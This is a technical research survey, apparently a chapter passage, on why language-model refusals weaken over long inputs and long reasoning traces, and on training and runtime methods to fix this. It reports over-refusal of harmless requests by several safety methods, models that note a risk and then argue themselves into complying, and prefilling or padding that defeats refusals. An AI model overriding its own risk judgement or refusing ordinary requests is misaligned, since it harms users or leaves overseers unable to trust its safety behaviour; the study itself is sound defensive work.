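Suppose a model has to copy a string of $n$ letters after a separator. The next letter it needs is always $n$ positions before the latest token. The model could learn a separate rule for each length in training: look back 10 positions for 10 letters, 11 for 11, and so on up to 50. It would then copy every training string perfectly but fail at 51 letters, because no training example required it to look that far back.

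Another rule is to take the letter just written, find it in the original string, and copy the letter after it. This rule works at any length but fails if letters repeat. In CABAD, one A comes before B and the other before D, so the rule doesn't determine which letter to write after A.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models could still copy long strings in which no symbol repeated, but had trouble with strings that contained repeated symbols.

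### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

To explain such differences, Huang and colleagues study an idealized learner that sees the right answer for every input up to some length and picks nearly the simplest transformer that reproduces them all. They prove that, once the training inputs are long enough, this learner also gets inputs of twice that length right, provided the task can be solved by an algorithm that uses position only to look at nearby tokens or to follow a repeating pattern.

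Programs in C-RASP, a small formal language that counts symbols and compares the counts, meet this condition. The team found such programs for 13 of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks and proved that none exist for the other four. Trained transformers generalized to longer inputs on the 13 tasks but not on the other four.

Two of the team's examples resemble ways of detecting a harmful request. A C-RASP program can check whether a pair of symbols occurs anywhere in the input by counting occurrences, but no C-RASP program can determine which symbol came last before a stretch of filler. The rule "refuse if the context contains an openly harmful request" is like the first task, and "refuse if the latest instruction, however far back, is harmful" is like the second. The analogy is loose, because these symbols have no meaning, but it suggests that refusal of openly harmful requests should extend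 to long inputs more easily than refusal that depends on finding the latest instruction.

Counting tasks differ in a similar way. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares checking whether a symbol appears more than $k$ times with checking whether it appears an even number of times, up to $k$. The paper's upper bound on the number of training examples needed grows polynomially with $k$ for the threshold task and exponentially for the even-number task. In the experiments, transformers also generalized to longer inputs much better on the threshold task.

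The original theory doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a model generalizes when shorter training inputs can reproduce what happens inside it on longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, add the number of examples. For training on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, they limit the error on longer strings to

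$$\text{error} \le \frac{c}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big]$$

Here $s$ is the number of distinct symbols, $C$ is a threshold length that depends on the models involved, and $c$ doesn't depend on $N$ or $K$. $\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

With two symbols and a threshold of 10, $a(9)$ is zero, so no number of nine-symbol examples gives any guarantee. $a(10)$ is about 0.001 and $a(20)$ is about 0.59, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 improves the guarantee as much as using about 600 times as many examples. The formula applies to an idealized learner without position encoding, so it can't predict a safe training length for a real model. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that in many experiments, too, model size and the number of examples did not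 determine success at greater lengths. Developers who add more short refusals may likewise see little improvement at long lengths.

Reasoning traces face similar limits. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) identifies copying text that contains repeats and finding the latest value of something that has changed as two obstacles to extending a trace beyond its trained length. The second could matter when a model judges a request harmful in its trace and later revises that judgement, because its answer should follow the latest one. Huang's proofs cover models with absolute position encoding or none, but Kraus and colleagues expect the same failures with rotary encoding.

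These failures are distinct from dilution. In Huang's theory, attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts dilution, but models still fail to generalize to longer inputs on some tasks.

### Unseen distances under rotary encoding

Under rotary encoding, only the slow pairs of numbers reach unseen angles in long inputs. The slow pair from the earlier example turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token. If a model is trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, that pair never gets past about 23 degrees during training, so most of the angles it reaches by 32,000 tokens are new.

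In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how these angles affect attention in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Within the training length, queries and keys form tight, separate clusters, and most query-key pairs have negative scores. The attention sink's key vector is very short, so its score is close to zero, and it gets most of the attention when no other key matches the query. Beyond the training length, rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap. Irrelevant tokens then score higher than the sink, and heads that should add nothing bring in unrelated content.

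Developers can avoid unseen angles by slowing the rotation. Position interpolation slows every pair in proportion to the increase in context length, so a model trained on 4,096 tokens and extended to 32,768 rotates each pair one-eighth as fast. YaRN mainly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found that without further training on long texts, YaRN behaved much like cutting the input to the model's trained length. The model still predicted text well, but it couldn't retrieve information from far back in the input. They attribute this to YaRN distorting the slow pairs most, because attention heads use those pairs to match content.

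If a safety instruction at the start of the context becomes unreachable in this way but the request does not, the model could comply and still write fluently. The model can neither fulfil nor properly refuse a request it cannot reach.

Even distances within the training length can be rare. In a text of $L$ tokens, only $L-i$ pairs of tokens are $i$ positions apart. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that in a common training corpus cut into 2,048-token pieces, distances of 1,024 or more make up less than 20% of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more make up less than 5%. When they replaced rare distances with common ones at inference, without changing the text or the weights, retrieval scores rose by an average of 18 points across seven open models. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that rare distances also explain why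 their agents did worse when padding separated the task from its execution.

### Long contexts and short refusals

Developers usually teach long-context ability in a separate stage, which *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) surveys across popular models. *Command A* (2025), for example, describes how Cohere trained its model on synthetic questions and answers about long documents, in sequences of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens, and describes safety training separately. A model can therefore learn to find facts in a book-length text without practising refusal at that length.

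Published figures on the length of safety data are scarce, and the available ones come from research projects rather than leading commercial models. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a safety reward and asked for traces of up to 4,000 tokens. Mianqiu Huang and colleagues (2025) built the LongSafety dataset, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name, because common safety datasets are relatively short. It has 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens.

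In a short refusal example, the request comes right before the answer, so the example fits the rules "refuse if the context contains a harmful request" and "refuse if there is harm in the last few hundred tokens" equally well. The two rules give different answers only when a harmful request is far from the answer. Henry and colleagues argue more generally that below some training length, the data can't distinguish certain competing behaviours, however many examples there are. Which rule the model learns then depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to learn. No experiment has yet established that refusal in current models follows the short-range rule.

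### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety training can be narrow in another way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with the base models behind them, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token of the answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

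$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_w p_{\text{aligned}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

If the aligned model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, and the base model reverses those probabilities, the divergence is about 1.8. If the models agree, it is zero. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

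Even a base model can look safe if its answers start with a refusal. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the answer already had a harmful beginning, the aligned models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

The training process explains much of this. People who write example refusals rarely start with a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalize. Later work locates the cause in the training signal, which *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds is strong at early tokens and decays at later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its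 assumptions, that standard training leaves late predictions close to those of the base model.

Safety training could mainly change the start of a reasoning model's trace or the start of its answer. If it changes the start of the trace, the request is still close by when the model first judges it, and a long trace matters only if the model later departs from that judgement. If it changes the start of the answer, every token of the trace adds distance between the request and the point where the model learned to refuse.

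*ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests a third possibility, that the effect of safety training may follow the model's decision about a request rather than a fixed position. In a model built to assess a request before replying, the effect was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that recorded the decision, and then faded. Changing that decision made the reply safer or less safe accordingly. This possibility would fit the finding that distilled models often settle on refusal in their opening sentence while GPT-OSS-20B takes longer. Measuring the divergence along natural traces of different lengths would test it directly.

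### Separating length from dilution

*Jet-Long* (2026), like *LM-Infinite* (2023), treats unseen positions and the spreading of attention as separate failures with separate remedies. Ordinary padding causes both at once. An experimenter can separate them by changing the length of the context while keeping the harmful share fixed, or by changing that share at a fixed length.

In the earlier arithmetic, with a score gap of 3, a 20-token request among 2,000 other tokens gets 0.17 of a head's attention, and so do 200 harmful tokens among 20,000 others. If refusal is weaker in the second case, simple dilution can't be the reason. In a context fixed at 20,000 tokens, increasing the harmful text from 20 to 2,000 tokens raises its share of attention from 0.02 to 0.69 without adding any new distances between tokens.

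In Chen and colleagues' repetition control, guardrail recall still fell by 18 points, which dilution of the harmful text can't explain. Long examples improved Ronchetti's detector, which is more specific evidence of poor length generalization. Mianqiu Huang and colleagues found that training chat models on long safety examples helped more on long inputs than training them on the same questions and answers without their contexts. However, the contexts sometimes contained the harmful content, so removing them changed more than length.

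Repeating a harmful passage is also a flawed control because it places a copy close to the answer, so a model that had learned only the short-range rule would still pass. A test of refusal therefore has to control the request's distance from the answer separately from its share of attention.

Existing tools make this possible. An experimenter can put a fixed stretch of harmless reasoning between a request and the answer, then hide that reasoning from attention while keeping the original position numbers. The request regains its share but remains far away. Alternatively, the reasoning can stay visible while altered position numbers, as in the method by An and colleagues, bring the request back within familiar distances. *EndPrompt* (2026) uses the same freedom in training, creating long distances in short texts by changing only the position numbers. The two explanations make different predictions:

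| Harmless reasoning | Distance to the request | If dilution is the cause | If unseen distance is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Long | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Hidden | Long | Refusal recovers | Refusal stays low |
| Visible | Shortened | Refusal stays low | Refusal recovers |
| Hidden | Shortened | Refusal recovers | Refusal recovers |

The last row checks that the interventions themselves don't disrupt refusal. The experiment would also need matched harmless requests, to rule out a general rise in refusals or a loss of ability. It would need measurements of attention too, because changing the position numbers can change the share of attention the request receives.

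Altering position numbers can't reveal every failure of length generalization, because a model might have learned to refuse only after a short trace, regardless of its position numbers. To test for this, a developer could train two copies of one reasoning model on the same refusals, one with traces of up to 1,000 tokens and the other with traces of up to 16,000, and compare where refusal begins to weaken. If it weakens later in the copy trained on longer traces, the training data matter. Training on longer traces could also teach attention heads to score requests higher, which would counteract dilution, so the result would be decisive only when combined with the tests in the table.

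### Refusals at lengths absent from training

The strongest evidence against this mechanism is that many models refuse openly harmful requests at lengths their safety training probably never covered. Most models in the comparison by Fu and colleagues refused them at 64,000 tokens, and GPT-5 refused them in agent tasks with even longer padding. These results would be very unlikely if refusal stopped working just beyond the length of the training examples. Developers may have used long safety examples without disclosing it, but many companies would have to have done this.

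The hypothesis is still plausible in a narrower form that excludes blatant requests. Spotting a blatant request is close to checking whether something occurs anywhere in the input, a task on which transformers generalize well to longer inputs. Long-context training also teaches a model to retrieve distant text, and once it has retrieved an obviously harmful sentence, the refusal behavior it learned on short prompts may still apply.

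A mismatch between long-context training and short safety training should be most visible in inferred requests. GPT-OSS-20B fits this pattern, since padding weakened its refusals but not its ability to work out harmless aims. We would expect this if its ability to use long inputs had generalized to greater lengths than its refusals had. Dilution of the harm signal could produce the same result, though, and models missed many inferred requests even without padding, so short training examples can't be the whole explanation.

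## Training methods and the mechanisms they target

If refusal weakens with length because safety examples are short, longer examples should help. One research group trained models on safety examples with long inputs. The models became safer, but most of the improvement did not depend on the length of the examples. Other training methods change how a model reasons about a request, and researchers have tested them mainly on short requests. These methods usually reduce compliance with harmful requests, but several also make models refuse many more harmless ones.

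### Long safety examples

The LongSafety dataset from Mianqiu Huang and colleagues pairs 17,000 long inputs with safe responses across eight tasks. Five tasks combine a harmless context with a harmful or misleading question, two place harmful information in part of the context, and one uses an entirely harmful context.

The team trained six open chat models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. It then tested them with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long inputs. Typically, one option was safe and relevant. The others reflected a misunderstanding of the task, missed the relevant information, or gave an unsafe answer despite showing awareness of the risk. The share of safe choices rose from 45% to 53% on average. When the team raised the length limit to 64,000 and then 128,000 tokens, the averages before and after training were the same.

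The gain carried over to input limits beyond the training length, but the untrained models did not get worse at those limits, so there was no decline for the training to correct. The inputs averaged 41,900 tokens, so raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 probably changed few of them.

A control experiment separates the length of the examples from their content. The team removed the long contexts, kept the same questions and responses, and mixed either version with ordinary long-context training data:

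| Safety data added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Common short safety datasets | 44.7% and 46.4% | 52.3% and 50.8% |
| LongSafety without its contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety | 54.5% | 63.7% |

More than 60% of the gain remained without the long contexts. The rest could come from better length generalization or from the harmful content in some of the contexts. On short adversarial prompts, Llama's safety score rose from 5.9% to 33.7% with the full examples but only to 13.8% with the shortened ones. This supports the second explanation, because long contexts should not have helped so much on short prompts if they only taught models to handle length.

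The models also improved by only about 1 point on the kinds of task they had trained on, compared with 12 points on the others. A general preference for cautious options could produce this pattern. The main results do not include an over-refusal rate, which would show whether the models had become too cautious. The training responses were short, so the experiment provides no evidence about long reasoning traces.

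### Recovering from a flawed start

In some distilled models, the opening sentence of the trace largely determines whether the model refuses. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that text from another model can have a similar effect. Four DeepSeek distillations with 7 to 32 billion parameters gave safe answers to 58% of harmful requests on average. When they had to continue from the first 200 words of a trace by the much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter version, the average fell to 37%.

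Starts from the safest distillation instead raised the average score for the four smaller models from 44% to 64%. But they lowered the score from 95% to 84% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already safer than any of the distillations. Continuing another model's text may therefore be disruptive in itself.

To teach recovery, Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning with deliberately flawed starts. For some harmful requests, they inserted the beginning of a trace from a poorly aligned model. For some harmless ones, they inserted the beginning of a trace from an overcautious model. The model then continued the trace and answered, and its reward depended on the final answer. For a group of $G$ attempts at the same request, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

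$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of four attempts recover from the flawed start and earn 1, while the other two follow it and earn 0. The first two then have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. The update covers only the tokens after the inserted text, so the model learns to recover from flawed starts without learning to write them.

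The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The team trained two DeepSeek distillations and compared them with copies trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the flawed starts. The models trained with flawed starts scored 12.3% higher on safety for direct harmful requests, 21.0% higher on safety for adversarial prompts, and 7.8% higher on helpfulness in the over-refusal test. They achieved these gains without inserted text at test time and kept their mathematical ability.

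Safety and helpfulness probably improved together because the training used flawed starts for both harmful and harmless requests. A model can't earn the reward by always refusing or by always continuing in the direction of the inserted text. The team also found that the length of the flawed starts and the share of prompts that had them controlled the balance between safety and over-refusal.

Increasing a model's size doesn't seem to guarantee that it can recover from unhelpful thoughts. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning. Peng's method targets early commitment and should help when a trace goes wrong. It is less clear that it would help after 40,000 tokens of unrelated reasoning, because the trace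 would contain no flawed argument about the request for the model to reject.

### Training against self-persuasion

A model can also recognize a risk and then reason its way into answering. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* divides each trace into three stages, in which the model becomes aware of a risk, analyzes it, and chooses a response. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases it analyzes, and in 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's, the model noted the risk and then overrode that judgement. Among the five models examined most closely, 57 to 59% of these reversals were cases where the model treated adding a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. In another 37 to 41%, the model reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent.

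The proposed remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, builds corrected traces from 15,000 harmful requests. One version rewrites the analysis and the choice of response but keeps the original recognition of risk. The other keeps the whole faulty trace and adds a self-check that corrects it. Training on the second kind of trace could teach the model to repeat the faulty reasoning, so the loss counts only the tokens in the self-check and the final answer, a set $T$:

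$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The faulty reasoning stays in the model's context, but training does not make the model more likely to produce it. With this restriction, 8.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses on WildJailbreak were unsafe, compared with 22.4% without it.

In Qwen3-32B, the average unsafe rate across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1% with rewriting and 9.9% with the self-check. Average accuracy on mathematics, science and coding fell by about 1 and 2 points respectively. SafeKey, which trains the model to produce a key safety sentence, reached a similar unsafe rate of 9.6%, but accuracy fell by 11 points, so correcting particular steps preserved more of the model's ability. The main results omit over-refusal, which is important to measure when a method trains only on harmful requests.

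Training a model to stick to its first judgement is less suited to requests whose harm the model must infer. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often missed the harm in such requests, and the training won't help if the model never judged the request harmful. Even when the trace mentions a risk, that mention may have had little influence on the answer.

### Selecting examples by the late drop

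Yin and colleagues use the size of the late drop in the refusal score to choose training examples. If $I$ is the score on the plateau before the drop and $I'$ is the score at the end, each example gets a misalignment score of

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

An example whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7, the size of the drop, and is a good candidate for training. An example whose score falls only from 0.9 to 0.85 gets 0.05, because the model already maintains its refusal.

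Yin and colleagues selected 700 of the 40,000 examples in the WildJailbreak training set. That is 1.75%, which fits the 1.7% in their abstract better than the 1.3% in their introduction. They then trained two DeepSeek distillations on these examples and compared the share of harmful outputs with the results of other selection methods:

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
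|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Selected by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected by a guardrail | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Selected by late drop | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement, although the full set worked better on every test. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by about 1 point with the 700 examples, compared with 2 or more points with the full set.

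The comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it can't show how much the selection score contributed. A small set might work well however the team chose it. The results also don't establish that training repaired the late drop. The probe behind the score may partly detect harm rather than refusal, in which case a large drop would identify a clearly harmful request that the model is about to answer. Such examples would be useful for training whether the model lost its refusal at the last moment or was never going to refuse. Measuring the drop again after training, along with over-refusal, would help distinguish these explanations.

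### Learning written rules

Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method from December 2024, should help most when a model has to work out whether a request breaks a rule. But even though GPT-OSS-20B knew the rules, its refusals of requests it had to infer did not stay stable as the input grew.

Models that learn such reasoning by imitation may acquire it only partly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* trained six small chat models on traces from seven reasoning models. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. A weak teacher could also damage other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48 to 57% of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

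The students remained inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests with an unsafe first response got safe ones more than half the time. In a student they examined in detail, predictions were closer to the original model's when the response was unsafe than when it was safe. The student had learned to write safety reasoning but kept some of its earlier behaviour, which could resurface from one sample to the next. Further reinforcement learning did not remove the problem.

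These results suggest that long traces may also fail because they give a student whose behaviour is still uncertain more chances to revert to the original model's behaviour. The experiments did not vary trace length, so this is a conjecture.

### Inferred requests and over-refusal

STAR-1 applies rule-based reasoning on a small scale, using about 1,000 training examples grounded in written policies. SafePATH instead trains a model to begin its trace with a short safety reminder. Fu and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with each method. The first two columns show the share of responses that did not fully comply with a harmful request, and the last shows refusals of harmless prompts:

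| Model | Explicit requests | Inferred requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both methods solved the explicit requests but not the inferred ones. With STAR-1, safety on inferred requests rose by only 21 points, while over-refusal rose by 35. SafePATH's larger gain is more encouraging, but some of it could reflect general caution too. The over-refusal test used ordinary harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the models would refuse a harmless aim that they had to infer. Fu and colleagues do not give the input length for these results, so it is unclear whether either method slows the decline with length.

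Ri and colleagues tested more methods on more models and found that most gains came with a similar cost. The table gives compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones for two of their four models:

| Method | What training adds | Qwen3-8B, harmful answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
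| STAR-1 | Reasoning based on policies | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | A key safety sentence | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | An explicit harm assessment | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own safety traces | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | Safety analysis suited to the risk | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | Preferences between safety traces | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

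A method that helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones should widen the gap between its refusal rates for the two. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was 7 points before training, 30 after RAPO and 1 after STAIR. RAPO therefore seems to have made the model better at telling the two apart, as well as more likely to refuse, although the original model refused so few requests that its gap could hardly have been wide.

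The same method can improve a weakly aligned model, but it failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which ended up refusing 67.5% of harmless requests and only 56.0% of harmful ones. STAR-1 and SafeKey made that model comply far more often with both kinds of request. GPT-OSS-20B already had better safety training than a weakly aligned model, and training it on another model's traces may have overwritten its own safety reasoning.

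Ri and colleagues also used the swings between refusal and compliance described earlier to test whether training made the visible deliberation affect the answer more. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own traces, reduced the number of swings that changed the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use outside traces, reduced swings overall but left the number that changed the answer about the same. These two methods also made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11.

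Fewer swings and higher over-refusal together suggest that these methods mostly change a model's default response. Fewer swings alone would not be a problem if the models made better decisions without them. Peng's flawed starts may be an exception because they improved both safety and helpfulness, but the study did not include them.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Ri and colleagues call for training that rewards real deliberation. Kim and Kumar (2026) offer one possible answer in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They too find that reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already settled on. They argue that a model should be able to explore a harmful interpretation of a request and still return to a safe answer, much as it can follow a wrong approach to a math problem and then correct it.

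Their method, SEAR, rewards a harmful request's trace $z$ for being harmful and its answer $y$ for being safe:

$$r_h(z) = \min(M(z),\, 0.3), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

Here $M$ is the highest harm score that a moderation model gives the text in any category. A trace with a score of 0.5 would earn a reward of 0.3, and an answer with a score of 0.05 would earn 0.95. Because the trace's reward is capped at 0.3, making the trace more extreme earns no extra reward. For harmless requests, the reward measures helpfulness.

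Kim and Kumar first added the trace reward and the answer reward together and applied the sum to every token. The answers soon became safe, but the traces kept growing more harmful and the answers to harmless requests became less helpful. When the researchers skipped examples whose answers already had the highest safety reward, the traces became less harmful. Training worked as intended only when they applied the trace reward to the trace tokens and the answer reward to the answer tokens.

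The final model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$, a combined measure of safety $s$ and compliance with harmless requests $c$. A version trained on answer rewards alone scored 0.892, and TARS-7B, a larger safety-trained model, scored 0.909. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71, so the separate rates are more informative than a small difference in the combined score.

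In another test, the researchers inserted harmful reasoning at the start of the trace. On one set of requests, the average safety score was 0.901 for SEAR, 0.894 for the version with summed rewards and 0.869 for the version with answer rewards alone. Separating the rewards added little to the model's ability to recover from harmful reasoning. The moderation model that supplied the training rewards also graded this test, which could favour models trained on its scores.

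SEAR shows that a model can write harmful reasoning and still answer safely, but not that the reasoning helps it do so. The model could learn to write a harmful passage and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Sampling answers before and after each change of direction in the reasoning, as in Ri's test, would help settle this. The method also deliberately fills traces with unsafe text, which is a practical problem where users or guardrails read them.

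### Length and over-refusal compared

The table lists the mechanism each method would correct and the evidence on length and over-refusal. Only LongSafety trained models specifically on long inputs. None of the studies tested whether safety gains persist after tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated reasoning.

| Method | Mechanism it would correct | Length tested | Effect on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
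| LongSafety | Poor length generalization | Inputs with limits of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens; no long traces | No rate in the main results |
| Flawed starts | Early commitment to a bad line of reasoning | 200-word starts; no long inputs | Helpfulness 7.8% higher than with the same training without flawed starts |
| Chain-of-Guardrail | Self-persuasion after noticing harm | Ordinary traces; no test of length | No rate in the main results |
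| Selection by late drop | Refusal lost at the end of the trace | Ordinary traces; no test of length after training | No rate in the main results |
| Deliberative alignment | Failure to recognize harm or apply a rule | GPT-OSS-20B in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens | GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of harmless requests in Ri's test |
| SafePATH | Early commitment to answering | Inferred requests; input length not given | Rose from 1.6% to 41.2% |
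| STAR-1 | Failure to apply a rule | Inferred requests; input length not given | Rose from 1.6% to 36.4% |
| Competing rewards | Reasoning that only confirms a settled response | Short requests; no test of length | Lower than in comparable models, by the combined score |

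## Corrections applied while the model is running

Developers can also correct a model without retraining it, by adding text to its context or cutting its reasoning short. Because the weights stay the same, these corrections help test the proposed mechanisms. If a model refuses more when a distant request is brought closer to its answer, dilution or distance becomes a more likely cause. But many corrections also include instructions to be careful, which could increase refusals even if the problem were unrelated to attention.

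### Repeating the request after the trace

Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues, who measured the input's falling share of attention as traces grow, propose a remedy called reasoning residual alignment. The model first writes a trace $Y$ from the input $X$. The system then adds the whole input again, so the model writes its answer from

$$[X;\,Y;\,X] \quad \text{instead of} \quad [X;\,Y]$$

The second copy appears only once, after the reasoning has ended, so it cannot change the trace.

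In the earlier arithmetic, with a score gap of 3, a 20-token request gets 0.09 of a head's attention after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. A second copy of the request, placed after the reasoning, raises the combined share to 0.17. This copy is also right next to the answer, and its tokens can attend to the reasoning, which the first copy's tokens could not. A gain in refusals could therefore come from the added attention, the shorter distance or the model's second reading of the request.

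Wu and colleagues tested it on the three disguises from their comparison of reasoning modes, with traces of up to 4,096 tokens. They also tried two other additions after the trace: a fixed safety reminder, and a short restatement of the request with an instruction to check its safety. These are Qwen3-8B's refusal rates:

| Condition | Disguise A | Disguise B | Disguise C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
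| Reasoning off | 92.3% | 85.6% | 46.4% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning on, nothing added | 57.4% | 73.1% | 40.0% | 56.8% |
| Restatement added | 62.5% | 74.2% | 45.7% | 60.8% |
| Request repeated | 64.6% | 73.7% | 47.1% | 61.8% |
| Safety reminder added | 66.3% | 76.4% | 48.1% | 63.6% |

On average, repeating the request restored 5 of the 18 points lost to reasoning. It recovered the whole loss under disguise C but hardly any of it under disguise B. Qwen3-14B gained a similar 4.7 points, but it is unclear what the method corrected in that model. Its starting rates are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a different condition, in which built-in reasoning was off and the prompt asked for reasoning.

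The safety reminder restored refusal better than repeating the request did, although the reminder contained nothing about the request. A new cue to refuse can therefore be at least as effective as repeating the request. This doesn't rule out a role for attention, because an instruction to check a request may lead the model to attend to it again.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using mathematics and logic problems that contained distracting text, where a cue to refuse should not help. Repeating the problem raised accuracy by about 3 points in all six comparisons, while the safety reminder lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4 points. On the mathematics problems, the reminder led to one fewer correct answer out of 240, and repetition led to seven or eight more. Neither difference would mean much in one comparison, but the consistent gains suggest that repetition does more than encourage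 refusal.

The study doesn't report how repetition affects performance on problems without distractions, or whether it makes the model refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful. It also has no control with neutral text of the same length. Varying the length of the trace would test dilution more directly, because a second copy should help more as the first receives less attention.

### Inserting a reminder when the model is confident

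SafeRemind adds a safety reminder during the reasoning instead of after it. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to label the paragraphs in 87 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to find out when a reminder might help. Paragraphs expressing doubt about whether the request was safe made up 15% of the traces that led to safe answers and 4% of those that led to unsafe ones.

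The model was also slightly more certain of its next token just before such paragraphs. The team measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, $H$ is 0.69. If one has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, $H$ is 0.50. Average entropy was 1.30 before the questioning paragraphs and 1.47 before the others. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning and needs a prompt to reconsider it.

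SafeRemind calculates the entropy of the next token after each line break in the trace. The first time the entropy falls below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a fixed passage as an explicit cue to refuse, and the model continues from there. The passage contains a question about whether the request is harmful, a list of 14 types of harm that the model must not help with, and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough.

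The team tested five models on four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 labeled safe on two of them:

| Model | JailbreakBench, before | JailbreakBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53% | 90% | 45% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% | 98% | 57.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71% | 98% | 64.5% | 100% |
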